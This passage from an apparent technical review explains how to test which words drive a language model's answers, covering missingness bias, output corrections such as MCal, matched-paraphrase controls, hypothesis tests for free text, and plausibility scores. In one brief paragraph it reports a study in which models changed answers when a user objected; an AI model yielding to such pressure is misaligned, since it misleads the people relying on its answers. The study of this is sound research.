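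The bias also made explanations unreliable. LIME explanations made with different fill colours agreed with each other hardly more than random ones did. A vision transformer, which reads an image as a set of patches, largely avoided the problem without retraining when Jain and colleagues left out the hidden patches. Because the remaining patches kept their positions, the closest equivalent for text is blocking attention to words rather than deleting them.

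Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often the model chooses each answer before and after random removals:

missingness bias = sum over y of q(y) × log[q(y) / p(y)]

Here p(y) is the share of original texts that get answer y, and q(y) is the share of altered texts that do. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares. If a model answers "yes" for 50% of clinical notes but only 20% after random words are hidden, the bias is 0.2 × ln 0.4 + 0.8 × ln 1.6 = 0.19.

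The bias can be positive even when the model answers as well as any reader could. For example, if an X-ray is right for 30% of notes and every word is hidden, the model's best guess is "no" each time. The share of "yes" then falls from 30% to zero, and the bias is ln(1/0.7) = 0.36. The bias can also be zero when there is a disturbance, because changes from "yes" to "no" can cancel changes in the other direction. The measure works best when the answers are about equally common and most of the text is still visible.

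### Correcting the outputs

Researchers usually treated the bias as a defect inside the network. Sridhar and colleagues argue that it is often superficial and that correcting the output is enough. Their method, MCal, uses the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

1. Run the model on a set of original texts and record its answers.
2. Hide random words in the same texts and record the logits z.
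3. Fit a correction Wz + b, with a matrix W and a vector b, so that the corrected logits reproduce the answers to the original texts as well as possible.
4. Repeat this for each share of hidden words, from none to 90%.
5. In later perturbation tests, apply the correction fitted for the nearest share.

The correction leaves the model unchanged. It has m² + m parameters for m possible answers, or six for "yes" and "no". The error being minimised is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and fitting took at most five seconds in the timed runs.

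In the redacted clinical note, the logit for "yes" is 0.49 higher than the logit for "no", which gives "yes" a probability of 0.62. If the model generally tends towards "no" on redacted notes, the correction might add 0.36 to the difference. The probability would then rise to 0.70, and the score drop would shrink from 0.18 to 0.10.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. Two contained multiple-choice exam questions, which they gave to Llama 3.1 8B with random words replaced by a placeholder. The table shows the missingness bias under different treatments.

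| Treatment | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting the words instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Further training on altered texts | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Blocking attention | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| MCal | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Deletion did not solve the problem for this model and made it worse on one dataset. MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining had the lowest on the other, a set of brain scans. Accuracy on altered inputs was about the same or better with MCal.

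The comparison somewhat favours MCal, because it used a separate correction for each share of hidden words, while retraining used a single model. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single correction usually does worse than retraining. Their main test of explanation quality used brain scans rather than text, and there MCal improved sufficiency scores for both LIME and Shapley-based explanations.

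Fitting the correction to the original answers poses a further danger for perturbation tests. Suppose an investigator fits it on notes from patients with fevers, always hiding the temperature. If the missing reading really makes an X-ray less advisable, the fitted correction will add the lost probability back, removing the temperature's real influence from the results along with the artefact. The investigator should therefore fit the correction on random removals, as Sridhar and colleagues did, rather than on removals of the target span.

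Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, propose a more cautious correction called ReCalX. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, which depends on the share of the input that is hidden. A temperature above 1 lowers an overconfident model's confidence, but the ranking of the answers never changes. ReCalX can therefore change score drops, but it can't create or remove a flip, or correct a model's tendency to choose one answer. In Sridhar and colleagues' breast cancer data, the missingness bias stayed at 0.102 after ordinary temperature scaling, which could not change it because the measure counts only chosen answers.

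Decker and colleagues also derive how poor calibration distorts importance. They define the predictive power of a set of features as the average improvement in the model's log-probability for the correct answer when those features are visible, compared with hiding everything. They prove that

predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error

The baseline bias measures how far the model's output differs from the true frequencies of the answers when everything is hidden. The information term is the information the output carries about the correct answer when the chosen features are visible, and a correction like ReCalX preserves it. The calibration error is the mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns and how often its answers are right, which makes useful features look less useful.

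This result applies to averages over a dataset. Decker and colleagues' bound for a single explanation is too loose to be useful. Even with perfect calibration, the bound at 95% confidence allows a mean squared error of 4.9 in the importance scores, which is more than the maximum of 4 by which two sets of Shapley values for a probability can differ on that scale. Their experiments used images and tabular data, so the benefit for text is untested.

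### Whether an adapted model is still the same model

One objection to each of these methods is that it explains a different model from the one in question. Hooker and colleagues defend ROAR by arguing that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. That inference is weaker for an individual note, because two models can reach the same answer from different sentences.

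How strongly the objection applies to Counterfactual Training depends on when the training takes place. If a hospital adapts its classifier before putting it into service, the objection doesn't apply, because the model it explains is the one that classifies patients' notes. If it adapts a copy afterwards to investigate a past decision, the copy may rely on different evidence from the original. Similar accuracy on intact notes would not rule this out. The hospital could also compare the two models on natural edits, such as a note with a normal temperature and no sentence about Monday. Agreement on these edits would make the copy a better guide to what the original did, but would not prove it.

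Output corrections are less exposed to this problem because they leave the network's computation unchanged, but they do change the quantity being explained. The original model gives the redacted note 0.62. The corrected figure of 0.70 estimates what the model would have given if redaction had not skewed its answers. A report can easily include both, since an investigator needs the raw figure to predict how the system behaves on redacted notes, while the corrected one is more useful for judging how much the reading contributed.

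These corrections also use only the logits, so two altered notes with the same share of hidden words and the same logits get the same correction, even if one lost decisive evidence and the other only contained a confusing marker. MCal can remove an average skew but cannot identify which individual score drops were artefacts.

### Models reached only through an interface

Many companies offer their models only as online services. Users of these services cannot change the attention mask or substitute the zero vector, and they can retrain the model only if the company offers that option. MCal needs a logit for each possible answer, which some services do not supply. Sridhar and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o-mini in a small case study on exam questions, assuming the logits were available. In one question, the word "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance after correction. They call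 the change potentially meaningful, but say medical experts still need to check it and it needs further tests of faithfulness.

Without logits, an investigator can estimate a probability by submitting the same note repeatedly, provided that the service samples its answers at random. This is slow. With a hundred runs, the investigator could estimate the redacted note's probability of 0.62 to within about 0.10, which is as large as the whole score drop for "Her temperature was taken". Reducing the error to 0.02 would take about 2,300 runs.

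Missingness bias is easier to measure, because the formula uses only the model's chosen answers. The investigator can hide random words in a few hundred notes, compare the share of "yes" answers before and after, and repeat this with several replacement functions. The function that shifts this share least is a sensible choice for the real test, although it may still disturb a particular note.

Examples in the prompt are a rough substitute for training, but in Aarnes and Setty's fact-checking study they may also have made a model answer "false" more often overall. An investigator who adds redacted notes as examples should so choose them that they cover both answers, in about the proportions found among real notes. The model can then become familiar with the redaction marker without learning to link it to one answer.

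## When a changed answer misleads

A changed answer is misleading when something other than the loss or reversal of the tested evidence caused the change. Unfamiliar text is one of at least four possible causes, and each needs its own check.

| Cause | Example in the clinical note | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The model draws "no" by chance | Run the unaltered note many times |
| Sensitivity to any rewording | "She has been coughing for five days" changes the answer | Paraphrase the note without changing its meaning |
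| Unnatural text | The model reacts to a marker or a gap | Put the same marker or gap in an irrelevant part of the note |
| Unintended change of meaning | A rewrite turns "has coughed for five days" into "coughed five days ago" | Compare the facts in the two versions |

The opposite error, an unchanged answer despite real influence, often comes from redundant evidence.

Sampling noise arises because many services draw each answer at random according to its probability. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 on the full note would answer "no" in one run out of five, and two runs on the same note would disagree 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 32% of the time. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied how often eleven models change an answer when a user objects to it, and replayed every conversation with the objection deleted. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed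 its answer in as many as 26% of these control replays. Attributing every changed answer to the objection would therefore have included changes that happen without it.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that rephrasing the questions changed 74% of the predictions of a model that interprets medical images, even though its accuracy was 78.7%. Further training cut the share of changed predictions to 13%, or 114 of 861. Only ten of those 114 changes came from rewrites that had altered or reversed the clinical meaning of the question, so unintended changes of meaning were a minor cause after the further training.

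### Why close decisions flip first

Whether an edit flips an answer depends partly on how close the model already was to a tie. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves the general rule for image classifiers, and nothing in the proof depends on images. If the margin is the gap between the scores of the chosen answer and the runner-up, a flip can occur only when

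margin ≤ change in the chosen answer's score + largest change in any other answer's score

with both changes taken as absolute values. A flip from a wide margin is therefore proof of a large disturbance, while a flip from a narrow one may need hardly any.

The flip rate over a whole dataset depends on how many cases are near a tie. For small random disturbances, a result in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) amounts to

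flip rate ≈ ½ × density of cases at a margin of zero × average size of the change in margin

With an average change of 0.4, about 6% of answers flip in a dataset where the density is 0.30 per unit of margin, and about 1% flip in one where it is 0.05. An investigator who compared only the flip rates would wrongly conclude that the first dataset was disturbed six times as much as the second.

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes and accents from French test questions or added typing errors. The heavier edits lowered the accuracy of six models by only 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points. In every model, correct answers became wrong most often in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the model's two most probable answers.

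Such disturbances can also push answers in one direction. According to *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), adding irrelevant text to questions about images changes a margin m to roughly am + b, where a and b are constants. With a = 0.9 and b = −0.45, every "yes" with an original margin below 0.5 becomes "no", and no answer changes from "no" to "yes". A one-sided pattern of flips therefore does not by itself show that the altered text contained evidence.

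Leaving out the close cases would not solve the problem. In Huang and Zhang's tests on moral questions, a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger near a model's decision boundary than on questions where the model always gave the same answer. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on the ten questions near its boundary and 25.5 points overall. But the questions with consistent answers made up most of the set and contributed about half of the total effect for the three models that opinions affected most.

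A flip also doesn't show how far the score moved, so studies should report score drops alongside flip rates. They should compare each tested edit with its control on the same cases, so that both start from the same margins.

### Patient gender against a paraphrase

*Compared to What?* shows how easily the effect of rewording can be mistaken for the effect of a particular fact. The researchers took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender wasn't clinically relevant, swapped every gendered term, and gave the questions to an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Its answer changed for 14.9% of them. When the researchers instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, the answer changed for 14.1%, so the first figure alone doesn't show gender bias.

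These percentages correspond to about 137 and 130 questions, a difference of seven. A rough standard error for the difference in flip rates is

√(0.149 × 0.851 / 919 + 0.141 × 0.859 / 919) = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points, twice the observed difference of 0.8. This calculation ignores pairing, because it treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of questions. In fact, each question received both edits. Questions near a tie tend to flip under either edit, so a paired calculation usually gives a smaller error. The researchers' own test kept the pairs together and gave a p-value of 0.272, still far from significant. The data remain compatible with a gender effect of a few percentage points.

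The result was different for a 70-billion-parameter model. Swapping gender flipped 7.4% of its answers (about 68 questions) and paraphrasing flipped 6.0% (about 55), a significant difference (p = 0.038). Without the paraphrase control, an auditor would have reported a gender effect of 7.4% for this model, although that is only 1.4 points above the rate for paraphrasing. The auditor would also have ranked the smaller model as more biased, although only the larger one showed a detectable gender effect.

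*Compared to What?* bases its explanation on a condition from epidemiology called treatment variation irrelevance, under which all versions of a treatment must have the same effect on the person who receives it. A drug trial can ignore the colour of the pills if colour has no effect on the patients. In text, "make the patient male" has many versions. An investigator can replace "woman" with "man", change the pronouns, or add "Sex: M", and a model may react differently to each. If it does, the effect of gender varies with the wording, and no single number describes it.

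One solution is to specify the edit so exactly that only one version is possible. Another is to try many versions and show that the effect is stable. The researchers instead estimated the average effect of their edits and tested whether it exceeded the effect of harmless rewording.

### Matched paraphrases and paired tests

When paraphrases changed 5% of a text's tokens, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home. When paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens, it changed 14% of its answers. A control paraphrase that changes much more of the text than the edit being tested would therefore make the edit's effect look too small, and one that changes much less would make it look too large.

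The researchers therefore matched each paraphrase to the edit under test. They had GPT-5.2 rewrite the original text until the share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the target. If 50 attempts failed, they kept the closest attempt that did not exceed it. In one 58-token text, swapping the patient's gender changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

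This worked for 196 of the 200 gender edits in the main experiment. It worked for only 43 of the 196 edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, because it is hard to paraphrase that much of a text without changing its meaning. The other controls changed too little text, which makes the tested edits look somewhat stronger than they were.

To measure changes that do not flip the answer, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a symmetric relative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

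JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P and Q are the answer probabilities before and after an edit, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when no answer has a nonzero probability in both.

For each text, the paired test takes

excess = JSD(original, tested edit) − JSD(original, matched paraphrase)

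and then asks whether the average excess is reliably above zero. Suppose redacting the temperature lowers the probability of an X-ray from 0.80 to 0.62, while a matched paraphrase lowers it to 0.74. Neither edit flips the answer, so the flip rate records no difference between them. The divergences are 0.029 and 0.004, and the excess is 0.025. One note proves nothing, but a consistent excess over many notes would show that redaction does more than rewording.

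### Reanalysing earlier audits

The researchers applied these tests to MedPerturb, an earlier study which had concluded that patient gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. The reanalysis used 100 descriptions of patients and three yes-or-no questions about care: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needed resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain language, or added colourful language. With two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change, this made 120 tests.

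Only five of the 120 tests reached significance, all for colourful language on the 8-billion-parameter model. Colourful language changed 17 percentage points more of this model's answers about managing at home than a matched paraphrase did. At the corrected threshold of 0.05/12 per test, chance would produce an average of about 0.5 significant results, so the effect is probably real, though part of it may come from the controls that were too light.

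Controlling only for sampling noise would have made the edits appear to matter much more often. The researchers drew ten answers to every prompt and tested whether each combination of edit, question and model changed the answers more than the model's ordinary variation. Of 24 combinations, 14 did, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a matched paraphrase. The two analyses used different statistics, which may account for some of the difference between their results.

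A method that rejects most effects might be too strict, so the researchers also tried an edit that had to change the correct answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the rates for paraphrases. They also tried an edit irrelevant to the question, adding one year to the patient's age, and it had almost no detectable effect.

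These checks show only that the method can detect a very strong effect. With 100 patients, many modest effects would go unnoticed, especially if the study counted only flips. For instance, the smaller model recommended resources for 99 of the 100 patients on the original texts, which left little room for the flip rate to show a shift. In simulations, the two divergences detected moderate effects far more often than the flip rate did.

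Another weakness is that divergences ignore direction. The researchers re-examined DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 social decisions that vary the person's age, race and gender. Changing the person from white to Black raised the log odds of "yes" from Llama 3.1 70B by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. None of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. But paraphrases could push half the answers up and half down, while a change of race pushed most of them the same way. Only the change of race would then be a bias, even though the effects were the same size. The researchers reported no test of direction for this benchmark, so their null result does not rule out discrimination.

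They did test direction in occupational biographies, and there they found an effect. Two Qwen3 models had to say whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. The researchers fitted a regression:

log odds of "professor" after the gender swap − log odds after the paraphrase = β × d + error

where d is +1 for a biography changed to female and −1 for one changed to male. The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models, so making the person female lowered the log odds of "professor" by half a unit. The log odds varied so widely between biographies (a standard deviation of about 15 to 20) that this seldom changed the answer. For the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase, about 31 biographies. A study that counted only flips would have found almost no bias.

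The researchers acknowledge that paraphrases can change meaning slightly. Such changes inflate the effect of the control and make the test more conservative, so a null result shows that the tested edit's effect was indistinguishable from that of rewording, not that the edit had no effect.

### Control edits for deletions and markers

A paraphrase is fluent, so it cannot show how a model reacts to broken text. An investigator who deletes a sentence or replaces it with [REDACTED] needs a control with the same kind of gap or marker. Investigators usually make one by altering an irrelevant span of equal length in the same way. The peptide redaction in the study of immune-cell receptors was a control of this kind.

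Suppose the clinical note also contains the sentence "Her appointment is at 16:45", and the model still gives "yes" 0.80. Deleting the temperature sentence lowers this to 0.62, and deleting the appointment sentence lowers it to 0.77. Then

excess drop = (0.80 − 0.62) − (0.80 − 0.77) = 0.15

The original probability cancels out, leaving 0.77 − 0.62. The control therefore lets us compare two notes damaged in the same way, rather than an intact note and a damaged one. Rejecting altered texts that look unnatural can reduce the disturbance, but it cannot measure how much remains.

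*Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) uses such a control for retrieved passages. The researchers removed either the passage that had supported the answer or the passage closest to it in length that did not contain the answer. Removing the supporting passage left accuracy at least 73.4 percentage points lower than in the comparison conditions, even under the most pessimistic assumption about failed runs. They had chosen the 64 questions because earlier runs showed the same pattern, so the gap is probably much smaller for ordinary questions.

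*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) used a similar control, which removed most of the apparent effect. It examines models that predict whether a scientific paper will be accepted, and compares deleting evidence with deleting neutral text in 93 papers. Across three models, the differences were 0.000, −0.031 and −0.028 standard deviations of the predicted score, and every interval included zero. Deleting evidence moved one model's score by an average of 0.125 standard deviations, counting moves in either direction. Without the neutral deletions for comparison, this would have looked like a response to evidence.

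This kind of control depends on someone deciding which text is irrelevant to the model, which is what the test is meant to discover. The appointment time could affect the answer even though it seems unrelated to X-rays, because the question is whether the woman should have one today, and a model might treat 16:45 as too late. Subtracting the control's effect would then remove some real influence from the result.

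The two deletions may also disrupt the note to different degrees. Deleting the temperature sentence leaves "the fever" unexplained, whereas nothing else in the note depends on the appointment. Important evidence tends to be more closely tied to the rest of the text, so deleting a control span will often disrupt the text less than deleting the tested one. Using several control spans shows how much the result depends on which control is chosen, but it does not remove this difference if none of them is as closely tied to the rest of the text as the tested span.

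*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) tests whether a system declines to answer when a clinical note does not establish whether diagnosis or treatment came first. A language model deleted the evidence without leaving a marker, because a marker could have revealed that something was missing. For the control, the model replaced a few words with synonyms and kept the evidence. The deletion also reordered and restructured the note, so the researchers attribute any difference to the edit as a whole rather than to the missing evidence alone.

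No single control deals with every cause, so some studies use several. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) pairs each question with four altered versions of its document.

| Change to the document | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the evidence | The original answer |
| Insert unrelated paragraphs from another paper | The original answer |
| Remove the evidence | The document is insufficient |
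| Change the evidence, and everything that depends on it, to support another answer | The other answer |

A model is sensitive to wording or distraction if its answer changes in the first two versions. If it gives the original answer in all four, it is probably not relying on the document's evidence.

### Testing for change in free text

The tests in *Compared to What?* need a fixed list of answers, and the divergences also need their probabilities. Neither is available when a model writes a paragraph of medical advice and the service returns only the text. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a method for such cases, which they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. It works as follows:

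1. Collect k responses to the original prompt and k to the altered one.
2. Convert each response into an embedding that represents its meaning. Calculate the similarity of every pair of original responses, and of every pair with one original and one altered response.
3. Calculate T, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two collections of similarities.
4. Shuffle the 2k responses into two random groups of k, recalculate T, and repeat this B times.

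The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as large as observed) / (1 + B)

If the edit had no effect, the responses would be interchangeable between the two prompts, and the observed T would look like the shuffled ones. With k = 20, there are 190 similarities within the original group and 400 across the two groups. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Shuffling reuses the same responses, so it requires no further model runs. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), an earlier version of the work, shuffled the similarities instead, which is less sound because similarities that involve the same response are correlated.

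Rauba and colleagues first tested the method by asking a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected medical roles such as "doctor" to leave the advice much the same, and roles such as "comedian" to change it. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 mostly behaved as expected. Their answers changed significantly in none of the eight tests with medical roles and in five of the eight with other roles. Across seven smaller models, answers changed significantly in 7 of 28 tests with medical roles and 6 of 28 with other roles. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust, but Llama 3.1 8B is an exception. Its answers changed significantly for three of the four non-medical roles and for none of the medical ones.

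T is hard to interpret without its p-value. For GPT-4, the nurse role gave a T of 0.20, which was not significant, while the comedian role gave a T of 0.32, which was significant. A T of 0.20 may therefore reflect only the ordinary variation between responses.

Whether a change counts as significant can also depend on the embedding. No medical role changed GPT-3.5's responses significantly with the embedding used in the main experiments, but every medical role did with three others. The comedian and the child still had the largest effects with those three, so the ranking of strong effects was more stable than the significance of weak ones. Longer prompts made changes harder to detect, and at 800 and 900 tokens no role had a significant effect. Testing one sentence in a long document may therefore take many more responses.

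The null hypothesis is that the edit changes nothing, so with enough responses the method could also detect the effect of a harmless rewording. Control edits are therefore as necessary here as they are for fixed answers. In a study of advice on heart disease, Rauba and colleagues made control edits that should not affect the advice, such as changing the patient's name, and target edits that should, such as changing cholesterol enough to alter the level of risk. They then counted how often the test detected a change after each kind. The test detected the most target edits with Phi-3 when they allowed false alarms on 1% of control edits, and with Mistral 7B when they allowed 5%. For the clinical note, the same design would compare how often the written advice changes after removing the temperature and after removing the appointment time.

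## Scoring how plausible an altered text is

A control edit measures how much one kind of alteration disturbs a model, but some texts altered in the same way are much odder than others. A plausibility score rates each altered text separately, so that the investigator can discard the texts that score badly or give them less weight.

### Likelihood and pseudo-likelihood

The simplest score is the log-probability that a left-to-right language model gives to the text. Longer texts have lower probabilities, so the usual score divides by the number of tokens n:

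mean log-likelihood = (1/n) × sum over t of log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Many papers instead report perplexity, which *MSDT* (2022) defines as p(w₁, …, wₙ)^(−1/n). This equals exp(−mean log-likelihood), so a lower perplexity means a more predictable text.

Dividing by n does not fully remove the effect of length. The first tokens of a text are the hardest to predict because the model has little context for them, and they make up a larger share of a short text. Deletion can therefore lower the mean even if the remaining text is natural.

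Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, studied a score for models such as BERT, which see the words on both sides of a gap. It hides each token in turn, records the log-probability of the right token, and adds up the results:

pseudo-log-likelihood = sum over t of log p(wₜ | all the other tokens)

Their example of "San Francisco" shows how the two scores differ. GPT-2, which reads from left to right, gave the phrase a log-probability of −8.693, of which −7.749 came from "San", because a text can begin in many other ways. RoBERTa gave it a pseudo-log-likelihood of −1.006, because "San" is almost certain once "Francisco" is visible. Pseudo-log-likelihood is closer to what a perturbation test needs, because it measures how well the parts of a phrase fit together, while log-probability measures how common the phrase is.

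The terms of the pseudo-log-likelihood also stay at roughly the same level along a sentence, so dividing by length works better. A sudden drop at one position can show where an edit has broken the text, although BERT also produced drops at lower-case first words and at the ends of sentences. On 67,000 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, the largest RoBERTa model scored the acceptable sentence higher 86.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for GPT-2. The main drawback is that the method is slow, because it runs the model once for every token.

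Models often split rare words into several tokens, and when the method hides only one of them, the model can guess it from the others. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, show that this inflates the scores of such words. They fix this by also hiding the word's remaining tokens to the right. Without this fix, a clinical note full of drug names could score as more natural than it is, and deleting one of those names could lower the score even if the note remained just as plausible.

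### Added surprise in the untouched text

A note about a rare disease may score badly before anyone alters it. An investigator can allow for this by scoring the same untouched words before and after the edit. Let u be the text that follows the edit, with m tokens:

added surprise per token = [log p(u | original text before u) − log p(u | altered text before u)] / m

weight = exp(−added surprise per token)

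In the clinical note, u is "The fever began on Monday", counted here as five tokens. The log-probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Second sentence | Log-probability of u | Added surprise per token | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her temperature is 39.4 °C. | −12.0 | 0 | 1 |
| (deleted) | −14.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Her temperature is not 39.4 °C. | −21.0 | 1.8 | 0.17 |

A weight of 0.61 means that the tokens of the last sentence have, on geometric average, 61% of their original probability. Negation gets a much lower weight because the scorer in this example treats the denial as if it meant the woman has no fever, which conflicts with the next sentence.

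Deleting the temperature adds surprise for two reasons. "The fever" now refers to a fever the note has not yet mentioned, and the 39.4 °C reading that made a fever predictable is gone. The second reason reflects lost information rather than unnatural text, since many real notes first mention a fever without giving a temperature, and the word is just as unexpected in them. The score therefore tends to penalise removing any evidence closely connected with the rest of the text, which is often the most important evidence. Scoring a version that begins "A fever" would help to separate the two effects.

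The measure also misses damage to earlier text. A left-to-right model scores the temperature sentence before it reaches the sentence about Monday, so altering the Monday sentence cannot change the temperature sentence's score. If the edit comes at the end of the document, there is no later text to score. Pseudo-log-likelihood avoids these problems because it can rescore the words on both sides of the edit.

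### Classifiers and distances

Instead of measuring likelihood, an investigator can train a classifier to tell real texts from altered ones. Let D be the probability it gives that a text is real. If it learned from equal numbers of each kind and its probabilities are accurate, then

D / (1 − D) = how common the text is among real texts / how common it is among altered texts

Weighting each altered text by this ratio would make an average over altered texts match an average over real ones. A text with D = 0.20 gets a weight of 0.25. The method fails for redaction if real documents never contain [REDACTED], because the classifier can then identify altered texts by the marker alone, and they all get weights near zero.

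People can do the same task. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, mixed real film reviews with reviews in which a program had swapped words for supposed synonyms. Judges told them apart with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers restricted the swaps more tightly, accuracy fell to 58.8%. Such judgments are a useful check on an automatic score, but they measure what looks odd to people, who may overlook patterns that affect a model.

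Another option is to measure how far the text lies from real texts in a model's embedding space. With h for the embedding of the altered text, and μ and Σ for the average and covariance of the embeddings of real texts, the Mahalanobis distance is

distance = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text's embedding lies from the average for real texts, giving more weight to differences in directions where real texts seldom vary. But embeddings mainly represent meaning, so a coherent note on an unusual subject may lie further from the average than a garbled note on a common one, such as a cough.

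### Thresholds and weights

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, scored 200 original texts by negative log-likelihood and set a threshold at the 99th percentile, so that about 1% of originals would exceed it. They then replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens in short film reviews and counted how many altered texts exceeded the threshold. The table gives the range across the three explanation methods used to choose which tokens to replace.

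| Replacement | Beyond the limit, Gemma fine-tuned for the task (%) | Beyond the limit, general instruction-tuned Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Infilling by one of three language models | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Mask token | 0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |

A filter with this limit would discard nearly every text with a mask token and keep nearly every infilled one for the general model, but would discard almost nothing for the fine-tuned model.

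Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, prefer weighting samples by plausibility to using a threshold. They argue that a threshold treats all accepted samples alike, and that users may find it too hard to choose one. Suppose an investigator deletes the temperature from three notes. The model's score drops by 0.18, 0.30 and 0.06, and the altered notes have plausibility weights of 0.61, 0.17 and 0.90.

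| Treatment | Average score drop |
|---|---|
| Keep all three, unweighted | 0.18 |
| Keep weights above 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Keep weights above 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Weighted average of all three | 0.13 |

The weighted average avoids the jump from 0.12 to 0.06, but it also has a hidden setting, the multiplier on the loss. The theory doesn't require exp(−loss) rather than, say, exp(−2 × loss), which would lower the weights for deletion and negation in the clinical note from 0.61 and 0.17 to 0.37 and 0.03. Weighting also reduces the amount of data, commonly measured by the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which is 2.3 for these three notes.

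Weights make sense only in an average. Multiplying the negation's drop of 0.45 by its weight of 0.17 gives 0.08, but this is not a corrected estimate of the negation's effect. The weight indicates only how far to trust the measurement, so it can't be used to work out what a better measurement would have been.

### Multiplying the answer by the score

Qiu and colleagues developed their weights for photographs. They give each altered picture an inlier score s, meant to approximate the probability that it comes from the same distribution as the original data. To calculate s, they compare the picture's features with the centre of each class and take the highest similarity. They then rescale the result so that the original picture gets 1 and a fully grey one gets 0. Their general rule multiplies the model's output by this score:

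p(class and natural | altered picture) = s × p(class | altered picture)

In the method RISE, which hides random parts of a picture many times and averages the masks in proportion to the model's confidence, this reduces the contribution of unnatural pictures. In OCCLUSION, which hides one patch at a time and measures the score drop, it can have the opposite effect. The printed formula lacks a closing bracket, so it has two possible readings. With the deletion figures from the clinical note, they are

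0.80 − 0.61 × 0.62 = 0.42

0.61 × (0.80 − 0.62) = 0.11

The general rule supports the first reading, in which an unnatural text makes the measured drop larger. Replacing the appointment time with gibberish with a score of s = 0 would then produce the largest possible drop, 0.80, although the note had lost nothing relevant. The second reading reduces the influence of unnatural texts, so anyone who adapts the method to text should use it and divide by the sum of the weights.

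The tests on photographs gave mixed results. The table shows the Deletion measure, which is the model's average confidence as pixels are removed in order of supposed importance. A lower score is better.

| Data and classifier | RISE, before → after | OCCLUSION, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.116 → 0.113 | 0.179 → 0.152 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.113 → 0.112 | 0.125 → 0.134 |
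| VOC, ResNet50 | 0.187 → 0.212 | 0.183 → 0.251 |
| VOC, VGG16 | 0.106 → 0.136 | 0.098 → 0.159 |

The inlier scores made five of the eight results worse on the Deletion measure. Qiu and colleagues object that this measure relies on unnatural pictures. All eight results improved on their corrected version, but it multiplies the model's confidence by the same inlier score the new methods use, so it is not an independent test. In a separate study, 39 people preferred the new explanations, which shows that the explanations looked better but not that they were more faithful.

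The inlier score also mixes how natural a picture looks with how closely it resembles some class, so removing the object lowers the score even if the remaining scene looks entirely real. Qiu and colleagues suggest using their approach for language models but did not test it on text.

### Similarity to the original

LIME already weights its samples, but by similarity to the original text. It chooses the linear model g that minimises

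sum over samples z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where f(z) is the classifier's output and π(z) grows with the number of words that z shares with the original. For "The movie was bad", the fragment "movie bad" has a cosine similarity of 2 / (√4 × √2) = 0.71. The natural sentence "I disliked that film" shares no words with the original and gets 0. LIME's weights therefore do nothing to exclude broken text.

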